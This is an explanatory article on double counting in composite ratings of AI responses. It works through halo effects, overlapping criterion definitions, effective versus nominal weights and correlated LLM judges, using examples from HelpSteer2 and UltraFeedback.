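# Double counting from halo effects and redundant criteria in helpfulness and honesty ratings

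## What is being rated, and how do the ratings become one score?

Developers of AI assistants often score a response on several criteria, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and then add or average the scores. This composite score can determine which of two responses a model learns to prefer, or how much reward the model receives during training. Double counting occurs when the same information has more influence on the composite than the developer intended because it affects several criteria. If the scores for helpfulness and honesty both rise when an answer is factually right, factual accuracy is counted twice. A criterion that doesn't overlap with any other then has less influence than its weight suggests.

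### Helpful, honest, harmless

The three criteria come from Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers chose these words because they are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want from such a system. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely, and asks follow-up questions when it lacks information. An honest one, "at its most basic level", gives accurate information. It is also calibrated, so claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and open about what it can do and what it knows. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory content, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with consequential advice.

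Askell and colleagues described the criteria as "subtle and ambiguous" and expected them to conflict, most clearly when a user wants help with something harmful. But the criteria can also overlap. Accuracy is the first item under honesty, and an assistant can hardly answer a factual question helpfully without being accurate.

A worked example in the guidelines for human raters published in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows the overlap. The prompt is a request for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One response begins "Eczema is a sign that both your body and soul may be tainted" and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. On scales from 0 to 4, it gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness, and it fails a pass-or-fail safety check. The competing response, a list of twenty mostly ordinary remedies that breaks off in the middle of a drug's name, gets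 3 on both scales and passes. The guidelines have no honesty scale. Correctness comes closest, at least to the part of honesty that concerns accurate information.

### Who gives the ratings

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used about 1,000 annotators in the United States, with at least three people rating each response. Agreement on helpfulness was mediocre at first, at 0.465 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Clearer instructions and filtering that removed about half of all annotations raised it to 0.791. The filtered dataset contains 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts.

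Ratings of that quality are expensive and slow to collect, so many developers instead use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares responses. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 255,864 responses from a pool of 17 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate them. They gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, presented four responses to the same prompt side by side, and required a reason for every score.

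Training a model takes scores for a great many new responses, and neither people nor a large judge can cheaply supply them all. For this developers build a reward model, which they train to predict ratings or preferences and then use to score responses in training. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, set out the usual recipe for learning from comparisons. The reward model assigns each response a number r, and the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is

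1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Wang and colleagues instead gave their reward model one output for each criterion and trained it to match the human ratings directly.

The two methods combine the scores at different stages. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the only label is which response won, after someone has combined several scores into one verdict. If the model instead has a separate output for each criterion, a developer can still change the weights after training. Either way, the model learns to reproduce the ratings, including any overlap between them.

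### Two rating schemes and their definitions

UltraFeedback has four criteria, which Cui and colleagues call aspects, each rated from 1 to 5. Argilla's documentation for its *ultrafeedback* task, part of a software library for producing such ratings, reproduces the guideline for each aspect.

| Aspect | What the rater assesses | Description of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Informativeness and correctness | "Contains significant inaccuracies or fabricated content" |
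| Truthfulness | Accuracy, without misleading or fabricated details | "Entirely unreliable due to hallucinations" |
| Honesty | Whether confidence matches correctness | "Confident but entirely wrong" |
| Instruction-following | Fit with the task's goal and restrictions | "No alignment" |

Factual error appears in three of the four rows. The eczema response is confident, wrong and made up, so a rater who followed these guidelines would have to rate it at or near the bottom for helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. It would probably also do badly on instruction-following, for the separate reason that the user wanted a list.

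Despite its name, the honesty scale partly measures knowledge. A response that amounts to "I don't know" gets 3, while a correct and confident one gets 5. An assistant that admits its ignorance every time therefore scores lower than one that happens to know the answers, although both are honest in the ordinary sense of the word. The scale also measures candour to some extent, since a response can reach 5 by pinpointing its own minor errors. Truthfulness and instruction-following also overlap, though to a lesser extent, because one of the listed types of hallucination is content that contradicts the instruction.

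Cui and colleagues split quality into aspects to make the rating task less ambiguous, and they have some evidence that it helped. They trained one reward model on the averaged aspect scores and another on a single overall score from GPT-4, with the same additional data. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons, the first model matched people's choices 65.2% of the time and the second 62.0%. On three other sets, the two were within a percentage point of each other. However, GPT-4 saw four responses together when it gave the aspect scores and only one at a time when it gave the overall score, which Cui and colleagues mention as a possible cause of the gap.

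The average of the four aspects has become a common training signal. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, uses GPT-4o as the judge. It takes the response with the highest mean as the preferred one and picks the rejected one at random from the lower-scoring responses. Melikidze and colleagues kept the four aspects and the average but used Qwen 3 235B, an open model, as the judge. They also replaced whole-number scores with expected values. If the judge puts 60% probability on a 4 and 40% on a 5, the aspect score is 4.4.

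None of these ratings measures harmlessness. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a check on 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's preferred response in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a safety scorer agreed in 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. One safety scorer and 500 pairs are thin evidence, but an average without a safety term contains nothing that favours the safer response.

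In the HelpSteer2 scheme, people rate responses from 0 to 4 on five main criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity and verbosity describe style, so a 4 on either is not better than a 0. Safety is only a pass-or-fail check. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", while correctness requires facts without mistakes and coverage of everything in the instruction. A rating of overall quality can hardly leave out correctness, so helpfulness includes correctness by definition.

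### The weighted sum

An average is a special case of a weighted sum. With three criteria, the composite score is

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where each x is a response's score on one criterion and each w is the nominal weight, the number written in front of that criterion. In the UltraFeedback average there are four terms and every nominal weight is 1/4. To rank responses for one of their training methods, Wang and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. With the guideline ratings, which include 3 for coherence, the tainted-soul response earns 0.65 + 0 + 1.35 = 2.00 out of a possible 7.60. The list of remedies, with 4 for coherence, earns 6.15. Wang and colleagues picked these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on a benchmark. So a nominal weight need not express anyone's view of how much a criterion matters, though people tend to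 read it that way.

A criterion's effect on the composite score depends on how its scores vary and whether they vary together with the other scores. We can define the terms using five invented responses.

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Each column has a mean of 3. Variance measures how far scores spread around their mean and is the average of their squared distances from it. For helpfulness, the distances are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 10, and the variance is 10/5 = 2. Honesty also has a variance of 2. Harmlessness has a variance of 0.8 because its scores stay closer to 3. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and is roughly the size of a typical distance from the mean. For helpfulness, it is 1.41.

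Covariance measures whether two sets of scores move together. To compute it, we multiply each response's difference from the mean on one criterion by its difference from the mean on the other, then average the products. Response A is 2 below the mean in helpfulness and 1 below in honesty, so its product is (−2) × (−1) = 2. The products for all five responses are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, so the covariance of helpfulness and honesty is 8/5 = 1.6. The covariance of harmlessness with either of the other two criteria is 0, because the products add up to 0.

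A covariance is hard to interpret by itself because it grows with the spread of the scores. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the two scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. Here the correlation between helpfulness and honesty is 1.6 / (1.41 × 1.41) = 0.8. This is high, but real ratings can correlate more strongly, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2 (0.94).

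Differences in spread can distort a summed score even when the criteria don't overlap. In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation is 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence, since nearly all the responses are coherent. If a developer added the two raw scores with equal weights, a typical difference in helpfulness would change the total about twice as much as a typical difference in coherence. The usual remedy is to standardize each criterion by subtracting its mean from each score and dividing the result by its standard deviation. Every criterion then has mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance of any two criteria equals their correlation.

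Standardization also shows when a seemingly respectable rating is below average. The tainted-soul response's 3 out of 4 for coherence is about one standard deviation below the HelpSteer2 mean of 3.64, giving it a standardized score of −0.98. Its standardized scores are −1.47 for helpfulness and −2.34 for correctness. Wang and colleagues standardized the composite before using it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which doesn't change the balance between the criteria. To even out the spreads, a developer has to standardize each criterion's scores before adding them. All scores from here on are standardized this way, so differences in spread don't affect the balance.

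Standardization doesn't change correlation, so helpfulness and honesty in the five invented responses still correlate at 0.8 afterwards. Overlapping definitions could produce such a correlation, and so could a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a response, or one salient quality, influences the scores on its other qualities.

Double counting is easiest to see on UltraFeedback's original scale. Suppose a user asks a simple factual question and the assistant replies in the right format, with full confidence, but gets the fact wrong. Under the guidelines, the reply gets 1 each for helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty and 5 for instruction-following, an average of 2. Correcting only the fact raises truthfulness and honesty to 5 and helpfulness to at least 3, which brings the average to at least 4.5. The correction adds at least 2.5 points because it raises three of the four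 ratings, even though the developer gave accuracy no weight of its own. If truthfulness were the only aspect to cover accuracy, the same correction would add one point.

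## How does overlap between criteria change their weight?

In the factual question above, one correction raised three scores at once. Across a set of responses, this kind of overlap appears as correlation between the criteria. A developer can use the correlations and the nominal weights to calculate each criterion's effective weight, which is the share of the composite's variance that the criterion accounts for. Variance is a natural measure here because a criterion on which every response gets the same score can't affect how the responses rank.

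### A criterion entered twice

The simplest overlap is an exact copy. Suppose a developer enters criterion A twice, under two names, alongside an uncorrelated criterion B, and gives all three entries equal weight. The composite is then 2A + B. If A and B each have a variance of 1, 2A has a variance of 4, because doubling a score quadruples its variance. Variances of uncorrelated scores add, so the composite has a variance of 5, and A accounts for 80% of it. If A had been entered once, it would have accounted for 50%.

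A fills two of the three places, so it has 67% of the nominal weight. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, adds weights in the same way: if two indicators measure the same thing and have weights w₁ and w₂, that thing has weight w₁ + w₂. A's share of the variance is higher, at 80%, because weights enter the variance squared.

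Exact copies of a criterion occur in practice. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a checklist for each prompt from five points of view, including those of a user, a domain expert and a linguist. An LLM judge answered yes or no to each item, and the score was the weighted share of items passed. Different roles sometimes produced the same item, and occasionally one role wrote the same item twice. Fu and colleagues deleted extra copies with identical wording so that they wouldn't count several times.

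This step does not remove reworded copies. One of their prompts is a request for the investment strategies and history of every company on the NASDAQ. Its checklist has nine items with a total weight of 25. One item is for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical, and another is for acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible. Each has a weight of 3, so a single sentence admitting the problem can earn 6 of the 25 points.

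### From correlations to effective weights

Most criteria overlap only in part. To handle this case, let w be the list of nominal weights and Σ the correlation matrix, a table with the correlation of every pair of criteria and 1s on the diagonal. The covariance of the composite C with criterion k is

Cov(C, xₖ) = wₖ + (the sum of wⱼρⱼₖ over all other criteria j) = (Σw)ₖ,

where ρⱼₖ is the correlation between criteria j and k. A criterion contributes its own weight, plus the weight of every other criterion in proportion to their correlation. As Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out for rewards in reinforcement learning, positively correlated scores therefore raise each other's covariance with the total.

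Multiplying each of these covariances by the criterion's own weight and adding the products gives the variance of the composite, written w′Σw. Each product is then that criterion's part of the variance:

effective weight of k = wₖ(Σw)ₖ / w′Σw.

*Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings* (Shear and Nath, 2024) recommends this measure for school ratings, and the measure has been standard in educational measurement since around 1970. When A is duplicated, each copy has a covariance of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 with the composite, and B has a covariance of 1. The shares are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which again gives A 80%.

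Suppose helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each have a nominal weight of 1. Helpfulness and honesty correlate at 0.8, as they did in the five invented responses, and each correlates with harmlessness at 0.1. Because the weights are all 1, each criterion's covariance with the composite is the sum of its column in the covariance matrix.

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
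| Correlation with helpfulness | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Correlation with honesty | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Correlation with harmlessness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Covariance with the composite | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Effective weight | 38% | 38% | 24% |

The variance of the composite is 1.9 + 1.9 + 1.2 = 5.0. If the three scores were uncorrelated, it would be 3.0. The overlap between helpfulness and honesty adds 1.6, and the weak correlations with harmlessness add 0.4. Harmlessness has a third of the nominal weight but contributes less than a quarter of the variance. Using weights of 1/3 instead of 1 would not change each criterion's share of the variance.

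Harmlessness loses more weight if it conflicts with the other criteria, as it may when many prompts ask for something dangerous. If it correlates with both at −0.3, the covariances become 1.5, 1.5 and 0.4, and its effective weight is 0.4/3.4, or about 12%. At −0.5 its effective weight is zero, so responses that score higher on harmlessness do no better on the composite, on average, than those that score lower. At −0.6 the weight is −9%.

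In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) object to effective weights because they can be negative, and a negative share of variance makes little sense. They prefer to measure the fraction by which the composite's variance would shrink, on average, if one criterion were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, this is the squared correlation between the criterion and the composite. In their example, a dean gives equal weight to standardized scores for publications, teaching and administration. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. The squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much. The effective-weight formula gives teaching 39% and publications 23%, a ratio of 1.7.

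Neither ratio is uniquely correct. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, showed that a component's unique contribution to the variance is unambiguous only if the components are uncorrelated. By convention, the effective-weight formula gives each of two overlapping criteria half of their joint term. Squared correlations credit the overlap to both criteria in full, so in the helpfulness example the values are 0.72, 0.72 and 0.29, which add up to 1.73. The two measures give different sizes for the imbalance, but harmlessness ranks last on both.

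### Uneven correlations

Beauducel and Kock (2026) argue in *Purely analytic composites* that when standardized scores are added with equal weights, the criteria that correlate most with the others contribute more to the total. In their simulations with five equally weighted scores, the contributions were nearly equal when all the correlations were about the same, and became less equal as the correlations varied more. So high correlations don't shift weight between criteria if they are equally high for every pair.

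Shear and Nath found a mismatch between nominal and effective weights in data on 420 Colorado high schools. The state gives a nominal weight of 40% to students' academic growth, 30% to achievement and 30% to readiness for college and work. Growth had the smallest effective weight, 28.7%, mostly because of its small variance. After Shear and Nath standardized the three scores, the effective weight of growth was 40.7%. Standardizing was enough here because the three correlations were similar, between 0.60 and 0.69. It isn't enough in the helpfulness example, where one pair correlates at 0.8 and the others at 0.1. Shear and Nath caution that a mismatch doesn't make a rating invalid, since there is no true school score to compare it with, but it can mislead people who assume the nominal weights show how much each score influences the rating.

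When criteria have different nominal weights, overlap can increase the lighter one's influence. Olaleye and colleagues trained a small language model to call software tools, weighting the reward for accuracy at 1.0 and the reward for correct format at 0.5. The format reward dropped to zero whenever the accuracy reward wasn't positive, so the two were correlated largely by design, at about 0.65 on average. Without correlation, format would have accounted for 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variance of the summed rewards. At a correlation of 0.65, it accounts for about 30%.

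Olaleye and colleagues also calculated the share of total variance that came from covariances between different rewards. This share was 34% with two rewards, 49% after they added a length reward, and 57% after they also added a structure reward. In the helpfulness example, the share is 2.0/5.0, or 40%.

### How halo accumulates

Effective weights can look balanced even when halo dominates the composite. If a rater's general impression affects four equally weighted criteria equally, all the correlations between them are the same, and each criterion has an effective weight of 25%. To see how much of the composite is halo, we need to split its variance by source.

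Suppose one rater scores responses on K criteria whose true values are unrelated, and any two scores correlate at h only because of halo. Each score then has a halo part with variance h and a remainder with variance 1 − h. The halo part is the same in every score, so K of them add up to K times one part, with variance K²h. The remainders are uncorrelated, so their variances simply add up to K(1 − h). The halo's share of the composite's variance is

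K²h / (K²h + K(1 − h)) = Kh / (1 + (K − 1)h).

When h = 0.3, halo accounts for 30% of the variance of a single score and 63% (1.2/1.9) of the variance of the sum of four scores.

| Correlation due to halo | 1 criterion | 2 criteria | 4 criteria | 10 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 46% | 63% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

Test designers know this expression as the Spearman–Brown formula, which describes how a test becomes more reliable as it gets longer. They welcome the effect because the questions are supposed to share the ability being tested. Here, the scores on different criteria share the rater's general impression, so a longer list of criteria measures that impression more reliably.

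Averaging scores across criteria doesn't reduce the halo. In the average of four scores, the variance of the remainder falls from 0.7 to 0.7/4 = 0.175, while the variance of the halo stays at 0.3. With a hundred criteria, the remainder's variance falls to 0.007 and the halo's is still 0.3. The remainder includes the rater's random errors, which are useful to reduce, but it also includes whatever is specific to honesty or to harmlessness, and averaging shrinks both.

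The same arithmetic applies to panels of LLM judges. If the errors of K judges correlate at φ, the panel is equivalent to K / (1 + (K − 1)φ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one if their errors had been independent.

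Using different kinds of judges may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, or 3.36 on UltraFeedback. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. In one test with 100 pairs of responses, counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance, but counting each pair as one observation gave 1.52. These correlations are between judges, not between one judge's scores on several criteria, so they illustrate double counting but don't measure halo effects.

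Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive what shared noise means for choosing the better of two responses. In their model, each criterion votes for one response and is right somewhat more often than chance. If the noise behaves the same whichever response is better, the probability that the weighted vote picks the wrong one is at most

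exp(−½ (w′μ)² / w′Σw),

where μ lists how informative the criteria are and Σ is, in this formula only, the covariance matrix of their noise. For K equally informative criteria with independent noise, the fraction in the exponent grows in proportion to K, so the bound on the error falls quickly. If the noise correlates at 0.3, the fraction can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times its value for one criterion. This is only an upper bound, and the actual error rate may be lower. But beyond a certain point, adding criteria with the same shared noise hardly improves it.

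### A change in the ranking

A shift in effective weight matters when it changes which response wins. Two more invented responses, F and G, illustrate this, with scores in standard deviations from the mean. F is detailed and accurate but includes a slightly reckless suggestion. G has ordinary content but is unusually careful.

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Helpfulness + harmlessness | All three |
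|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| G | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the developer scores only helpfulness and harmlessness, G wins by 0.7. If the developer adds honesty at the same weight, F wins by 0.3. Helpfulness and harmlessness still have equal nominal weights, but F's strength now counts toward two criteria, while G's counts toward only one. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted the honesty score to add.

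The criteria can overlap badly even when such reversals are uncommon. If the scores follow a normal distribution with the correlations in the running example, adding honesty reverses the order of about 12% of randomly chosen pairs of responses. If the composite determines the preferred response in a reward model's training data, those pairs get the opposite label.

### Different responses, same weights

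A criterion's effective weight depends on the set of responses. Harmlessness could have an effective weight of 24% on everyday questions and 12% on a set with many dangerous requests, even with the same judge and the same nominal weights. Within a single dataset, a correlation across all prompts reflects differences between prompts as well as between responses. Easy questions, for example, may get better answers on every criterion. But a developer who ranks responses to the same prompt needs the correlations among those responses. Olaleye and colleagues calculate their percentages from correlations across whole training batches, and they distinguish this from a method that standardizes rewards separately for each prompt, which depends on the correlations within prompts.

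Overlap also doesn't change the trade-off between criteria. As Paruolo and colleagues explain, the ratio of two nominal weights determines how much one score must rise to make up for a one-point fall in the other. The OECD handbook therefore treats the weights in a sum as trade-offs, not as measures of importance. In the running example, a gain of one standard deviation in honesty makes up for a loss of one standard deviation in harmlessness, whether or not honesty and helpfulness are related.

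Scores on overlapping criteria seldom change alone. A response that is one standard deviation above the mean in honesty is, on average, 0.8 above it in helpfulness and 0.1 above it in harmlessness, so its composite is 1.9 above the mean. For a response that is one standard deviation above the mean in harmlessness, the composite is 1.2 above. A model that learns to be more harmless without changing anything else still gets the full point for it, but a model that learns something that improves helpfulness and honesty together is rewarded for both.

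## When is a correlation double counting?

The formula for effective weight uses only the correlations and the nominal weights, so its result is the same whatever made the criteria correlate. In the running example, harmlessness accounts for 24% of the variance whether the raters were careful or careless. Deciding whether the sum contains a mistake, however, requires knowing the cause of the correlation.

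### Four ways to get the same correlation

Suppose a user asks why their car battery keeps going flat. One response gives friendly, well-ordered steps for testing the battery, but ends with a claim that the alternator is certainly to blame, which nothing in the question supports. The rater likes the steps and gives the response 5 for honesty without noticing the overclaim. This is a halo effect, and the composite score counts the steps twice, once under helpfulness, where they belong, and again under honesty.

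Another response adds four paragraphs on the history of lead-acid batteries. An LLM judge that favours long answers might treat the extra text as thoroughness when it scores helpfulness and as openness when it scores honesty. Length would then count twice, even though neither criterion mentions it. Scoring one criterion at a time, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopts as its main method to guard against halo, may not help here, because the judge sees the same padding each time. If the extra text contains a useful step, though, the higher helpfulness score is justified, and only the higher honesty score is a mistake.

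Now take a model that is good at car electrics. Its response names a likely cause, a boot light that stays on, and adds that the description isn't enough to tell whether the alternator is failing too. A weaker model picks the wrong cause and sounds sure of it. Over many questions like this, the stronger model rightly scores higher on both helpfulness and honesty. Its capability gives the user both a working car and a fair idea of how far to trust the diagnosis, so a developer who values both is right to add the two scores.

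Overlapping definitions can cause double counting even when the rater makes no error. Suppose a response gives the resting voltage of a healthy car battery as 9 volts, when the correct figure is about 12.6. If the guidelines include factual accuracy under both helpfulness and honesty, a careful rater has to lower both scores for the same wrong number.

### True and illusory halo

People who study exam marking have long had names for part of this distinction. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) explains that "true" halo is correlation that exists because the criteria are related, while "illusory" halo comes from the rater's errors of judgment. It lists three causes of illusory halo: a rater may let a general impression affect every score, give too much weight to one salient feature such as legible handwriting, or fail to keep the criteria apart,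 perhaps because of tiredness or unfamiliar guidelines.

A developer can use the distinction to tell whether the rater made an error, but the four battery responses show that it doesn't determine whether the composite counts something twice.

| Cause of the correlation | True or illusory halo | Does the composite count something twice? |
|---|---|---|
| General impression | Illusory | Yes, whatever made the impression |
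| Length | Illusory, unless the extra text improves both qualities | Yes, length |
| Capability | True | No, if the developer values both results |
| Overlapping definitions | True | Yes, the shared item, here accuracy |

So a developer who removed every rating error would still have double counting if the definitions overlapped.

An observed correlation also doesn't reveal how much of it is illusory. Eckes and Jin quote Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, who wrote in 1993 that the correlation between ratings combines the true correlation with the net effect of the rater's distortions. Suppose, as before, that halo makes up a share h of each score's variance, but that the true qualities behind the rest now correlate at ρ. The observed correlation is then

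r = h + (1 − h)ρ.

An r of 0.8 could mean that there is no halo and the true correlation is 0.8, that halo makes up half of the variance and the true correlation is 0.6, or that halo makes up 80% of the variance and the true qualities are unrelated. Collecting more ratings of the same kind gives a more precise value of r, but one equation still can't determine both the halo share and the true correlation. For the same reason, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) warns that raw correlations between criterion scores are not by themselves evidence of halo.

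Separating true from illusory halo requires either a different way of collecting ratings or further assumptions. Researchers have compared ordinary ratings with those of experts, but experts may have halo effects too. They have also compared one rater scoring every criterion with several raters scoring one criterion each, though Eckes and Jin note that separate raters can still respond to the same features of the work. Murphy and colleagues concluded that it was "impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings".

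Eckes and Jin think this is no longer true in general, because of a statistical model that sorts raters into two classes. Most raters should give lower scores on harder criteria, and the model flags those whose scores don't reflect the difference. When they applied it to the marking of German writing tests, it flagged three of twelve raters in one of two datasets as possibly showing a halo effect, but it fitted the data no better than a model without halo. It also assumes that all the criteria measure a single ability. This may suit a language test, but it means the model can't estimate how strongly two distinct qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, are truly related.

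### Does correlation call for correction?

The case for correcting a composite because its criteria correlate can be put in three steps:

1. Correlated criteria share information.
2. In a sum, shared information enters once for every criterion that carries it.
3. Therefore, correlated criteria need a correction.

The first premise is true if "share information" means that one score helps to predict the other. At a correlation of 0.8, helpfulness predicts 64% of the variance in honesty. The second premise is true as arithmetic, and it is why the variance of the composite in the running example is 5.0 instead of 3.0. But the conclusion also requires the premise that shared information should count only once. That depends on what the developer values, and the first two premises don't support it.

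Suppose a tenant choosing a flat cares about warmth and quiet. Double glazing improves both, so the two ratings correlate strongly across the flats on offer. A flat with double glazing is better in two ways, so it is right to count both advantages even though they usually come together. But if the tenant added "has good windows" as a third criterion, they would be counting warmth and quiet twice, unless good windows also mattered for some other reason, such as their looks.

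A developer can apply this to AI responses by holding one criterion fixed, for example by comparing two responses that solve the user's problem equally well, only one of which labels its guesses as guesses. If the developer prefers that one, honesty has some value that helpfulness doesn't already cover, and a response that is both honest and helpful may deserve credit for both. The check works better on the parts of a criterion than on the criterion as a whole. Under UltraFeedback's guidelines, calibration would probably pass because the helpfulness scale doesn't mention it, but accuracy would fail because a response can't become more accurate without changing its helpfulness as the guidelines define it.

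Economists have the same argument about national well-being. The Human Development Index combines income, education and life expectancy, and *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) cites a correlation of about 0.8 between these dimensions. The paper leaves open whether double counting is a problem there. It describes one view, taken from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, that it matters a great deal whether the same people are ahead in everything, so an index that removed the correlation would hide an important fact about the society. This reason doesn't carry over directly to scoring single responses, but a simpler one does, which is that a long life isn't worth less to someone because they also went to school.

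Double counting can also occur when the correlation is zero. Suppose a helpfulness scale rewards accuracy and detail, while a clarity scale rewards accuracy and penalizes detail to the same extent. If accuracy and detail are unrelated and vary equally, the two scores are uncorrelated. Their sum is

(accuracy + detail) + (accuracy − detail) = 2 × accuracy.

Each criterion has an effective weight of 50%, so the usual calculation shows nothing wrong, although accuracy counts twice and detail has dropped out.

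### What a weight of 1 means

The missing premise depends on what the weights are meant to represent. Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three interpretations and point out that their mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

A weight can be the value of one raw point on a criterion, so that the weights set the trade-off between criteria. Correlated criteria then need no correction, because a response that is one point better on two criteria gains the value of both improvements. However, standardizing the scores changes the weights, because it divides each one by its criterion's standard deviation. The developer should either add the weighted raw scores or state the values per standard deviation from the start.

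A weight can instead apply to what Olaleye and colleagues call decorrelated components, which are versions of the scores transformed to be uncorrelated while staying as close as possible to the originals. They base their whitening method on this interpretation. They find it intuitive that a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't grow just because length correlates with accuracy.

A weight can also be read as setting the covariance that a criterion should have with the composite. Equal weights then mean that every standardized criterion has the same correlation with the composite. Olaleye and colleagues mention this reading but don't pursue it. It fits the measure of importance that Paruolo and colleagues prefer, at least when the relationships are linear, because equal covariances mean equal squared correlations with the composite.

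In the running example, each reading turns nominal weights of 1, 1 and 1 into different multipliers on the standardized scores. The first row applies if the developer stated the values per standard deviation. The last two columns give the totals for F, the detailed and accurate response with a slightly reckless suggestion, and G, the ordinary but careful one.

| What the weight means | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | F | G |
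|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per unit of score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Weight on a decorrelated component | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Covariance with the composite | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1.08 |

F wins on the first reading and G wins on the other two, even though the scores, correlations and nominal weights are the same in all three. More data would make the entries in the last two rows more precise, but it wouldn't show which row the developer meant.

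Decancq and Lugo trace this limit to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They explain that weights that depend on the data, unlike weights that express values, change when the data change, even if people's values don't. Suppose helpfulness and honesty correlate at 0.4 on a new set of prompts, with the other correlations as before. On the covariance reading, their multipliers rise from 0.51 to 0.65, and the multiplier for harmlessness falls from 0.90 to 0.87. A developer who wants each criterion to have a fixed influence on the ranking should accept this change, but it is an error if the developer meant the weights as rates of exchange between criteria.

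### Overlap in what people value

The OECD handbook on building indices takes a similar view. It reports that developers have often dealt with correlated indicators by dropping some of them or cutting their weights. It accepts a rule-of-thumb threshold above which a correlation is a symptom of double counting, but warns that adjusting weights because of apparent redundancy "could be dangerous". Its example is an index of how ready countries are for electronic business, in which the percentage of firms using the internet and the percentage with a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003. But a firm can use the internet without having a website, and the two indicators may capture different aspects of technology adoption. The handbook does not settle whether these two indicators double count, and recommends that developers examine what each indicator means as well as the statistics.

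Decision analysts also put the test in terms of preferences. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) says that adding weighted scores is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. It lists as a warning sign someone refusing to state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion. AI ratings can easily fail this condition. A developer might give up some honesty for more helpfulness in a harmless conversation, but would hardly want a more helpful answer to someone building a bomb. The condition concerns what people want, so checking whether criteria are correlated won't show whether they meet it.

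The guide recommends swing weighting to set the weights. People imagine one option for each criterion, with that criterion at its best level and all the others at their worst, then rate how much each improvement matters. If the criteria cover separate things, the resulting weights remain correct however strongly the scores correlate. But swing weighting doesn't protect against overlapping definitions. Suppose a developer values accuracy at 40 points, usable instructions at 20, openness about uncertainty at 20 and harmlessness at 40, so a response with all four is worth 120.

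| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty means openness only | 60 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| Honesty also includes accuracy | 60 | 60 | 40 | 160 |

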